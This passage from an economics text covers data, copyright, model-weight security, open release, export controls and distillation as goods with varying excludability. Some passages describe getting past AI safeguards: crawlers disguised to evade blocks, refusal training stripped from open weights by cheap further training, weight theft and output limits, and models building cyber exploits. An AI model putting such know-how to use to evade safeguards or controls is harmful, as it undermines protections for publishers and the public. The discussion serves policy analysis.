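A company that sells a copy of its data can still use the data, so it mostly loses the profit from being the only one to have it. That profit is rival, even though the data is nonrival in use. Suppose a delivery company's traffic data saves it $1 million a year in fuel and earns it another $2 million because its only competitor, which lacks the data, can't match its prices. If the company sells the competitor a copy, it still saves the $1 million but loses the $2 million. The competitor would gain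 at most $1 million in fuel savings, so it can't offer enough to cover the seller's loss, and the sale doesn't happen.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples for several developers. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, then prepared to take its work elsewhere. Google's training examples would have worked just as well after Meta had seen them, but they could have shown Meta which abilities Google was trying to improve.

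Whether hoarding data is wasteful depends on whether the seller's loss from sharing it is also a loss to society. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that the market in their basic model is efficient, unlike the one Jones and Tonetti describe. This is probably because Farboodi and Veldkamp treat the seller's loss as a loss to society. In the delivery example, most of the seller's loss would reach customers as lower prices, so the refusal to sell is wasteful. If selling medical records exposes patients, society loses too, and the owner is right to hesitate.

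### Stale data and the cost of using it

Data also loses value with time. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a depreciation rate for data that a firm uses to forecast something that keeps changing:

depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here Ω is the precision of the firm's forecast, or one divided by its expected squared error. The random change each period has variance σ², and ρ measures how strongly the present carries over into the next period. Better-informed firms lose a larger share of their knowledge when conditions change. With ρ and σ² both equal to 1, a firm with a precision of 0.25 loses 20% in a period, and a firm with a precision of 1 loses half. Accounting rules, by contrast, write off all data over three years, as they do software.

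An algebra textbook loses little value as training material over time, while yesterday's news may be useless for answering questions next month. News publishers can therefore keep selling access to new articles even if every developer already has the old ones, an advantage that a novelist whose books are on a pirate site doesn't have.

The same theory helps explain why companies give services away. Customers who pay nothing for an app still barter their data for it, and a young company may rationally operate at a loss to collect that data. Larger companies have more customers, so they collect more data and improve faster. A newcomer that cannot buy data may therefore stay small, a harm of hoarding that the original welfare table mostly leaves out.

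Even when an owner is willing to sell data, someone must clean the records, convert them to a common format, check the legal permissions and connect them to the buyer's systems. Suppose an AI service costs $1 per customer for computation and $1 for this work. If better models and chips halve the computation cost every year but the cost of preparing data stays the same, the total is still about $1.03 after five years, and further progress in computing can reduce it by only 3 cents. In a growth model with such a fixed cost, better AI models cannot sustain growth unless methods of moving data also improve.

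In this setting, barriers to moving data can both raise the cost of today's service and leave less data for developing the next one. Rules that stop two agencies or two countries from combining their records therefore slow growth. But safeguards that people trust can speed it up if they make patients or companies more willing to share.

### How websites keep crawlers out

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it or never read it.

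Many more website owners now ask crawlers not to collect their text. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that within a year, owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of all the text in C4 and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. These restrictions don't affect the copies of C4 that developers already have, so they mainly limit newcomers and anyone who needs newer text.

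Compliance with robots.txt is partial and seems to be getting worse. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI crawler requests ignoring the file rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, so its figures warrant some caution. Researchers at Duke University also found partial compliance in their institution's server logs. Crawlers obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

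An owner can go further and have the server refuse a crawler's requests. This works against crawlers that identify themselves honestly. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to get past such blocks. Perplexity disputed this. The owner could require everyone to log in, but would then lose casual readers and visitors from search engines.

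In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a way for publishers to charge for crawling. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. Cloudflare also began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers, to give developers a reason to pay.

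Publishers can't easily exclude Google because it uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for the AI summaries above the results. A publisher that blocks the crawler also disappears from Google's search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers refuse the AI uses while staying in search.

### What developers pay

Reported prices differ enormously, partly because the sellers differ in how well they can keep developers out.

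| Material | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp articles, old and new (OpenAI, 2024) | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit posts (Google, 2024) | About $60 million a year |
| *New York Times* articles and recipes (Amazon, 2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Some HarperCollins nonfiction (Microsoft, 2024) | $5,000 per book for three years |
| Pirated books (Anthropic's settlement, 2025) | About $3,000 per book |

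Reddit can block unlicensed crawlers, sue the operators of those that get through and offer new posts every day. The owner of a small blog has none of these advantages and usually gets no payment, even if the blog is well written.

No developer could pay book prices for all its training data. A book of 130,000 tokens at $3,000 costs about 2.3 cents per token, so 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model, would cost $230 billion. At one cent for a web page of 1,000 tokens, the same amount of text would cost $100 million. A leading developer can afford crawling fees of that size, but they would shut out most universities. If publishers charged researchers less, this price discrimination could help, as it does for access to models.

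### What copyright protects

American courts have mostly let developers train on books they obtained lawfully. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup allowed that too. But it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, and he did not find that to be fair use.

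Anthropic settled the second part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Under Alsup's reasoning, the company could have avoided that payment by buying used copies for a few dollars each and scanning them. His ruling lets authors charge for a copy of a book, but not for training a model on it. Later claimants have focused on how developers got their copies. In January 2026, Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion, alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs.

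Other judges have given more weight to lost profits. One test for fair use is the effect of copying on the market for the original, which is close to a test of whether the parties are rivals for profit. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. In June Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case about books, but only because the authors presented too little evidence of harm. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

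These trial court decisions don't bind other courts. If Chhabria's view prevails, developers will need licences for much of what they now take without permission, and copyright will make published text considerably more excludable. Alsup's view would leave owners relying on technical access controls and contracts.

### Why withholding data later does not undo training

If an owner withdraws a document after a model has been trained on it, the model's weights do not change. Each batch of training text changes the weights slightly, and the next batch starts from the changed weights. After trillions of tokens, the influence of one document is spread across the weights and mixed with that of all the other training text.

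The reliable way to remove a document from a trained model is to train the model again without it. If the first training run cost $100 million, removing a single article this way costs about the same. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust the trained weights to suppress particular material, but a little further training has often restored it.

Courts disagree about whether a model's weights legally contain its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, finding that the model does not store the pictures it learned from. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, which the models could reproduce almost exactly. The decisions concern different models and laws, and a model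 may well memorise a famous lyric but retain no recognisable trace of an obscure photograph.

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission did so in a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Such an order covers the model on the company's own servers but not copies that other people hold. Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

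### Trusts, cooperatives and the cost of upkeep

Owners who want a say in training have to set their terms before it starts, and negotiating with each owner separately is expensive. If each agreement costs $20 to reach and a developer needs one from each of 10 million website owners, the developer spends $200 million before paying anyone for data. Savona describes the result as a tragedy of the anti-commons. Unlike an overfished fishery, the resource goes underused, because too many people each have the right to refuse access to it.

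One remedy is for owners to bargain together. In a data trust, a trustee manages the pooled data and has a legal duty to act for the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. The European Union's Data Governance Act gives such intermediaries a legal framework. Savona sees this as a way to encourage sharing for purposes such as health research without handing control to large platforms.

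Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom provided much of the theory for this in 2007. They accepted that copying knowledge does not use it up, but pointed out that storing it, checking its quality and recording where it came from require labour and equipment, which are limited. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to AI. He sorts shared resources into data, compute, models, knowledge (including tests of models) and energy, and asks how well the institutions that manage them follow the rules Ostrom found in long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems.

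Wikipedia's articles are a public good, but the servers that deliver them are a common-pool good as long as they are open to everyone. Anyone may copy the articles and pictures without taking anything away from other readers. In April 2025, however, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that downloads of images and videos had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. About 65% of its most expensive traffic came from automated programs.

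Free-riding is the main difficulty with shared governance, and Garrido-Merchán lists it among the risks. Suppose a cooperative spends $10 million a year to maintain a dataset worth $2 million a year to each of 20 developers. The total benefit is $40 million, and if all the developers contribute, each pays $500,000. But if the dataset is free to download, any developer can save $500,000 by letting the others pay. If enough do this, the cooperative runs out of money, even though using the data does not deplete it.

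Two of Ostrom's rules address the problem directly. A lasting commons has clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and what members may take is related to what they contribute. Both rules require a way to exclude people who won't contribute. An irrigation association can exclude a farmer by closing his gate, but a cooperative that has published its dataset can no longer cut off access to it. Ostrom's other rules, such as voting, monitoring and graduated penalties, can make members more willing to contribute, but they have little effect on outsiders who already have a copy.

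A shared dataset needs either a continuing subsidy or some service that its managers can withhold. Wikimedia keeps its articles free to copy but sells companies a faster and more reliable feed of them. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers. Their fees pay for the servers and staff, which are rival goods, unlike the text.

For confidential data, such as medical records, a trust can keep the files on its own computers and let developers run their training programs there. With federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together while each keeps its own patients' records. The trust can then charge every developer, refuse those its members distrust and stop further training at any time. It still has to decide who may take the finished weights, because anyone who has them can use what the model learned without returning to the trust.

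## Model weights: theft, release and export control

A weights file contains a model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. In February 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, for anyone to download. At one byte per parameter, the file is 744 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, common in data centres, can transfer it in about ten minutes.

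Producing the file cost far more. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 7 × 10^24 operations. At $2 an hour for an H100, that is about $10 million of computing time, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Leading closed models cost more to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

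Weights are nonrival, and they stay excludable only while every holder guards every copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a thief who gets a copy may also learn something about how the developer built the model. But weights are easier to protect than know-how, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers and cannot do the same with what its staff remember.

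### Security as the cost of exclusion

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and used their answers to define five levels of security for weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
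| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor log-in, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of every sensitive use, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
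| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation, with some measures that still need development |

The third level calls for two independent layers of security, and the fourth calls for four. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating all of them is one in 100 with two independent layers and one in 10,000 with four. Real layers are seldom fully independent, because one trusted employee may be able to get past several of them.

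Weights are harder to protect when a company also wants to sell access to the model. They would be safest on machines with no outside connection, but customers expect answers at any hour. Hardware limits on outgoing data are a partial solution, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a million users each receive 10,000 tokens a day, the service sends out about 40 gigabytes of text daily. Under a limit of that size, removing GLM-5's weights would take at least 19 days, even if no customer received an answer. With 100 million users, the limit would have to be a hundred times as high, and the minimum would fall to about four and a half hours.

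A developer may also choose less security than the public would want. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $1 billion in lost profit and other people $9 billion. An upgrade that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2% is worth $80 million a year to the developer and $800 million to everyone together. If the upgrade costs $300 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

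In 2025 leading developers were aiming for the middle of RAND's scale. Anthropic strengthened its security that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures, which included early limits on outgoing data, should stop most attackers other than sophisticated insiders and states that target it specifically. Google DeepMind tied its safety framework to RAND's levels, recommending the second level for models that could help people carry out biological attacks and the fourth for models that could largely automate AI research. These were the companies' own goals and assessments. Companies may be unable to reach higher levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who define a parallel scale for know-how, think its top two levels might require government help with measures such as vetting staff to state standards.

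By 2024, RAND had counted one certain leak of a leading model's weights and one arguable case. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the weights leaked through parties the developer had trusted with them. Public leaks are weak evidence about espionage, however, because a state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them.

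### How many chips a stolen model needs

A thief with the weights still needs chips to run them. GLM-5 fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that server costs $16 an hour to rent.

DeepSeek's published figures help to estimate how many chips a larger service would need. Over one day in early 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, to produce 168 billion output tokens. Its model had 671 billion parameters, so GLM-5 should need a similar number of chips, or somewhat more, for the same work.

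| Use | Output per day | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Depends on demand | 8 |
| A million people chatting, 10,000 tokens each | 10 billion tokens | about 110 |
| A million people using AI agents, 1 million tokens each | 1 trillion tokens | about 11,000 |

The shortage of chips therefore does little to stop a thief from running a modest chat service. It is a much bigger obstacle to running agents, which may work for hours on one request. Eleven thousand chips would cost about $190 million a year to rent, and a cloud company would notice a customer renting that many.

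Even for agents, the limit is on how much work a thief can do per day. Eight chips can do in 100 days what 800 chips do in one, so a patient thief can still finish a large job. The limit protects people best against harms that need volume or speed, such as fraud against millions of people at once or competing with the developer for its customers. It protects them least when one result from a single copy of the model is enough to cause harm. A serious flaw found in widely used software, or a method for making a dangerous pathogen, is information that others can copy and use without AI chips.

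In software security, open models may already have reached this point. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a September 2026 test in which an unnamed American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged that model too dangerous for general release. The committees also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are weaker evidence of what attackers can do by running their own copies of a model, because this attacker could have bought access from a company that hosts the DeepSeek model.

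The comparison with Mythos Preview also suggests that keeping its weights private, even if they never leaked, withheld that level of skill from the public for only about five months. That may have been long enough to repair many of the flaws such a model could find, but too short to justify security spending based on the assumption that the secret would last for years.

### Open release

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately turns them from an excludable good into a public one. RAND observes that securing any particular copy then has no value. A developer can publish closed weights later, but cannot make them excludable again once it has.

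The economic case for release is that any cloud company can run an open model, so competition removes the markup that would otherwise turn some users away. Users can also change the model in ways its developer would never have paid for. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models, but can adapt open ones to local languages and laws. Researchers with the weights can also examine a model's internal workings, which they can't do from its answers alone.

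*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts these benefits but stresses that nobody can recall an open model and that users can bypass its safeguards. Those safeguards come mostly from extra training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can train it further. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

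Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models on text from which they had removed information useful for biological weapons. Further training on 300 million tokens of text containing such information did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a request. Filtering is also less promising for cyber attacks, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming.

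Because release is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even when a model is probably safe. Suppose releasing a model now rather than in a year would bring $200 million of benefits. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model has a dangerous ability that would cause $10 billion of harm if anyone could download it. The expected harm is $500 million, so waiting is better if a year of testing would reveal the danger. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $100 million, so releasing now is better. There is less reason to wait if testing would probably miss the danger or if another company is about to publish an equally capable model.

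Open release also leaves less money for training. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, replied that he misunderstands how markets create value.

Ball has a financial interest in the question, but growth theory supports his argument for companies that sell only access to models, because they need a markup to recover their investment. The argument is weaker for a company that earns its money in other ways. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and it joined Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

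The House committees report that the Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Some developers have also begun to add licence conditions requiring large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. These conditions restore a little excludability, but only against companies that obey them. A developer can sue a well-known American business that ignores the terms but can do very little about an anonymous criminal.

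### Withdrawing a model that companies have adopted

The committees spent seven months examining how American companies, mainly Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, as one would expect if open weights are a public good.

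The committee chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to deal with. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product for another company, which may not know which model the product contains.

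The comparison holds better for finding the models than for replacing them. The committees say that replacing a model's derivatives can take months of work. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they also warn that removing Chinese models from the economy would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Both estimates could be true, since a month's work on each of thousands of products adds up. But changing a model doesn't require physical work on towers. Most of the work is retraining the replacement on the company's own examples and testing it, and the same servers can usually run the new model.

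A ban on use would also leave copies of the files on drives around the world, including those of people who intend harm, though Airbnb would presumably comply. But users benefit from this permanence, a point missing from the Huawei comparison, because Alibaba cannot switch off the copies that Airbnb runs on American servers. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but that would affect future versions, not the ones companies already have. Airbnb depends on Alibaba for improvements, but it could keep using today's model for as long as it was good enough.

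### The American control on closed weights

The United States first tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Exporters needed authorisation to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to a broad set of countries, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule made an exception for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. It also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad, and covered some weights produced in other countries if the developer had trained them on chips made with American technology.

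The export controls exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was sensible because restricting a model's export achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. It also meant that each stronger open release, from any country, would shrink the set of controlled models.

The export control on model weights never had much effect. Morrison Foerster explains that in May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's obligations would have begun, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS formally removed the export category for weights, although many accounts call the 2025 announcement a repeal. The rule that removed the category also extended control over hardware by restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring protections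 on remote computing into line with those on physical shipments.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including foreign staff at its American offices, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

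*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted partners for Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the requirement altogether on June 30. The order could work overnight because the weights had never left servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published them, the same order would have stopped almost nobody from using the models.

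Its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Handing over the weights would probably count as releasing technology. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for controlling the transfer of closed weights than for controlling remote use of the models, even though it no longer has a rule written for weights.

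Controlling open weights would be harder. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. Before release, governments can restrict the chips that a developer needs. Afterwards, they can pressure companies that host or use the model. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table".

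### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop files from leaving the country. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters also published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

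Large companies did obey the export rules. Netscape sold Americans a browser with strong encryption and gave foreigners a weakened version. In 1995, a French student broke the weaker encryption in about eight days. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption for ordinary customers abroad but did little to stop anyone determined to get it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

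Closed weights are easier to control than encryption was. PGP's source code fitted in a book, but GLM-5's parameters would fill about 1.5 billion pages at 500 to a page. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on any home computer, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Encryption's central ideas were also public before the government tried to restrict them, whereas only one company holds a new model's weights at first.

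Open weights have only one of these advantages, the need for chips. Anyone can download them, and American export law has no direct power over a file that a Chinese company publishes in China. A control that bound only American developers could lead foreign users to adopt Chinese models, much as they turned to non-American encryption products in the 1990s.

The courts may also object. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected encryption source code as speech. It withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but another appeals court reached a similar view in 2000. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include safeguards for speech. The argument for protecting weights looks weaker than the one for source code, because programmers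 write code partly for other programmers to read, while people don't read a model's billions of weights to learn what its developers think. A judge could still decide that publishing weights is protected because it is a way for researchers to share their work.

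## Paid access to models as a club good

A developer that sells access to its model is in effect running a club, since it can refuse anyone who doesn't pay or breaks its rules. Economists developed the theory of clubs in the 1960s, with swimming pools as their main example.

### Buchanan's swimming pool

In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), Buchanan observes that rich households tend to own private pools, while communities with lower incomes organise shared pools. Samuelson had dealt with goods that one household uses alone and goods that everyone uses together. Buchanan wanted a theory for the cases in between, where the main question is how many people should share.

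Buchanan also objected to Samuelson's way of deciding how much of a public good to supply, because outsiders can't observe what a good is worth to each person. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he saw clubs as a way for people to pay exactly what they want to pay. They show what a swimming pool is worth to them by joining the club or staying away.

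Suppose a pool costs 100 a year to run and the members split the bill equally. With n members, each also puts up with crowding that is as bad as paying n. The yearly cost to each member is then:

100/n + n

In a club of five, each member pays 20 and crowding adds 5, for a total of 25. The total is the same in a club of 20, where each member pays 5 but crowding adds 20. The cost per member is lowest, at 20, when the club has ten members. Up to that point, a new member saves the others more than the extra crowding costs them. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw suggests thinking of crowding as the point when a nonrival good becomes rival.

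The club could also build a bigger pool. The best number of members and the best pool size depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both together, as a guide to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) explains.

Real members don't all swim equally often, so Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, in a 1986 textbook, recommend a charge for each visit that matches the crowding it causes. If the ten members do swim equally often, each adds 1 to the crowding that ten people feel, so each should pay about 10. Together they pay about 100, which is what the pool costs.

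### Why a model has no ideal number of users

A model's weights can serve any number of customers, but a surge in use can overload the chips and slow responses for everyone. Developers charge business customers by the token, much as Cornes and Sandler would have a swimming pool charge by the visit. Some also give discounts to customers who can wait until demand is lower.

Developers also limit how fast each customer may send requests. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists limits for Anthropic's Claude that run from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in the highest. Google allowed free Gemini users 5 requests a minute and paying users up to 1,000.

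Unlike most clubs, a developer can relieve crowding by adding more of the same equipment. Suppose the swimming club can build k identical pools, each costing 100, and spread its members evenly across them. The cost per member becomes:

100k/n + n/k

This depends only on the number of members per pool. It is 20 with one pool and ten members and still 20 with 1,000 pools and 10,000 members, so the club no longer has an ideal size.

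Suppose the members must also share a single design cost of 1 million, as a developer's customers share the cost of training. With 10,000 members, this adds 100 each, for a total of 120. With a million members, it adds 1 each, for a total of 21. Each new member who covers the cost of another place in a pool lowers the cost for the rest, so the club should keep growing.

In practice, new chips take months to arrive and need electricity, so models get crowded for a while. But when Anthropic agreed to a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity, it also raised Claude's usage limits.

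Crowding therefore explains little about who lacks access to a model in the long run. Some people can't afford the price, which includes a markup to pay for training. Others can pay, but the developer or a government denies them access because it thinks they would copy the model or use it to do harm.

### An index of "quasi-public goods"

Zhang and Zhang call language models "quasi-public goods" because many people can use them at once, developers can restrict access, and people who never use a model may still gain or suffer from it. The first two properties alone define a club good. Zhang and Zhang also try to measure all three properties.

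The Public Goods Index scores each model from 0 to 1 on non-rivalry, non-excludability and effects on other people, then averages the three scores. Llama has the highest average (0.767), followed by Qwen (0.633), Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383), though only some of the underlying numbers are measurements.

| Component | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Counts of visits or downloads |
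| Capacity | Assumed to be at the maximum for four of the five models |
| Licence and price | Fixed points for each category, such as 0.5 for a restricted licence |
| Benefits to others | Mostly counts of academic citations and downloads |
| Misuse, bias and environmental cost | The authors' judgements, partly from published reports |

Because capacity is the same for four models, their non-rivalry scores mostly reflect popularity. ChatGPT scores lowest, at 0.50, because it has 1.6 billion visits a month. But a popular service with enough chips may be less crowded than an unpopular one with too few. Measuring crowding would require data on waiting times or refused requests.

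Qwen's non-rivalry score makes even less sense. It is only 0.30, partly because people had downloaded the model 40 million times. Someone who downloads Qwen runs it on their own machine without slowing down anyone else, so those downloads are evidence that the model is nonrival.

The arithmetic also has problems. ChatGPT's five scores for effects on others average 0.42, but Zhang and Zhang print 0.35. They also report that Llama and Qwen took the top two places in over 95% of tests that varied the weight on each of the three properties between 0.2 and 0.5. By the printed scores, however, Claude beats Qwen for well over 5% of the weights in that range. For example, Claude scores 0.65 and Qwen 0.55 when non-rivalry has a weight of 0.5 and the other two properties have 0.25 each.

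Zhang and Zhang prove that companies restrict their models more than is good for society. This follows from standard economics, because a company that closes a model ignores what customers lose through higher prices and what others lose because they can't learn from it. But the proof leaves out any misuse that closing the model prevents, even though Zhang and Zhang rate both open models as high risks for misuse. Once that is included, a company might restrict its model too little or too much.

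### The risk from each new member

If each of a club's 100 members has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking what the club shares, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 63%, the same as for 100 holders of the same file. If the club can keep growing, the risk added by the next member also matters.

Each new member adds less to the yearly risk of a leak as the club grows, because a new member's leak does no further damage if someone else has already leaked the secret. The first member adds 1 percentage point, the 101st adds 0.37 points and the 301st adds 0.05.

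Suppose a leak would cause society a loss of 1,000 and each member's access produces a benefit of 5. A club of 50 then produces benefits of 250 against an expected loss of 395, while a club of 200 produces benefits of 1,000 against an expected loss of 866. If all members are alike, sharing a secret is therefore worthwhile only when the club is large enough.

Members differ, so a developer can admit only a few organisations that gain a great deal from access and are unlikely to leak. The calculation also covers only secrets that, once leaked, can't be leaked again. If members might instead use a model to commit fraud or break into computers, each new offender does further harm, so the total risk keeps rising with membership.

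Customers who buy access to a model never hold its weights, so they can't leak them. But they can train their own model on its answers if they collect enough of them.

### Distillation as a partial leak

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill, although the teacher's weights never leave the server.

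AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from published research. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

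A model's answer is nonrival once a customer has it. The developer charges for the computing time that produced the answer, and that price may be far below what the answer is worth to a competitor. At $15 per million tokens, a competitor would pay $480,000 for 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Those answers may help it match skills that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

If a developer could recognise competitors among its customers, it could charge them more. Instead, American developers' contracts restrict using outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. A developer that discovers a breach can close the account, but it can't recover the outputs.

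The leak is only partial, however, because distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, AsiaOne notes. The 32 billion tokens in the example are about a thousandth of what Zhipu used to train GLM-5, so the competitor still has to do most of the training itself. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

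### How much Chinese developers have copied

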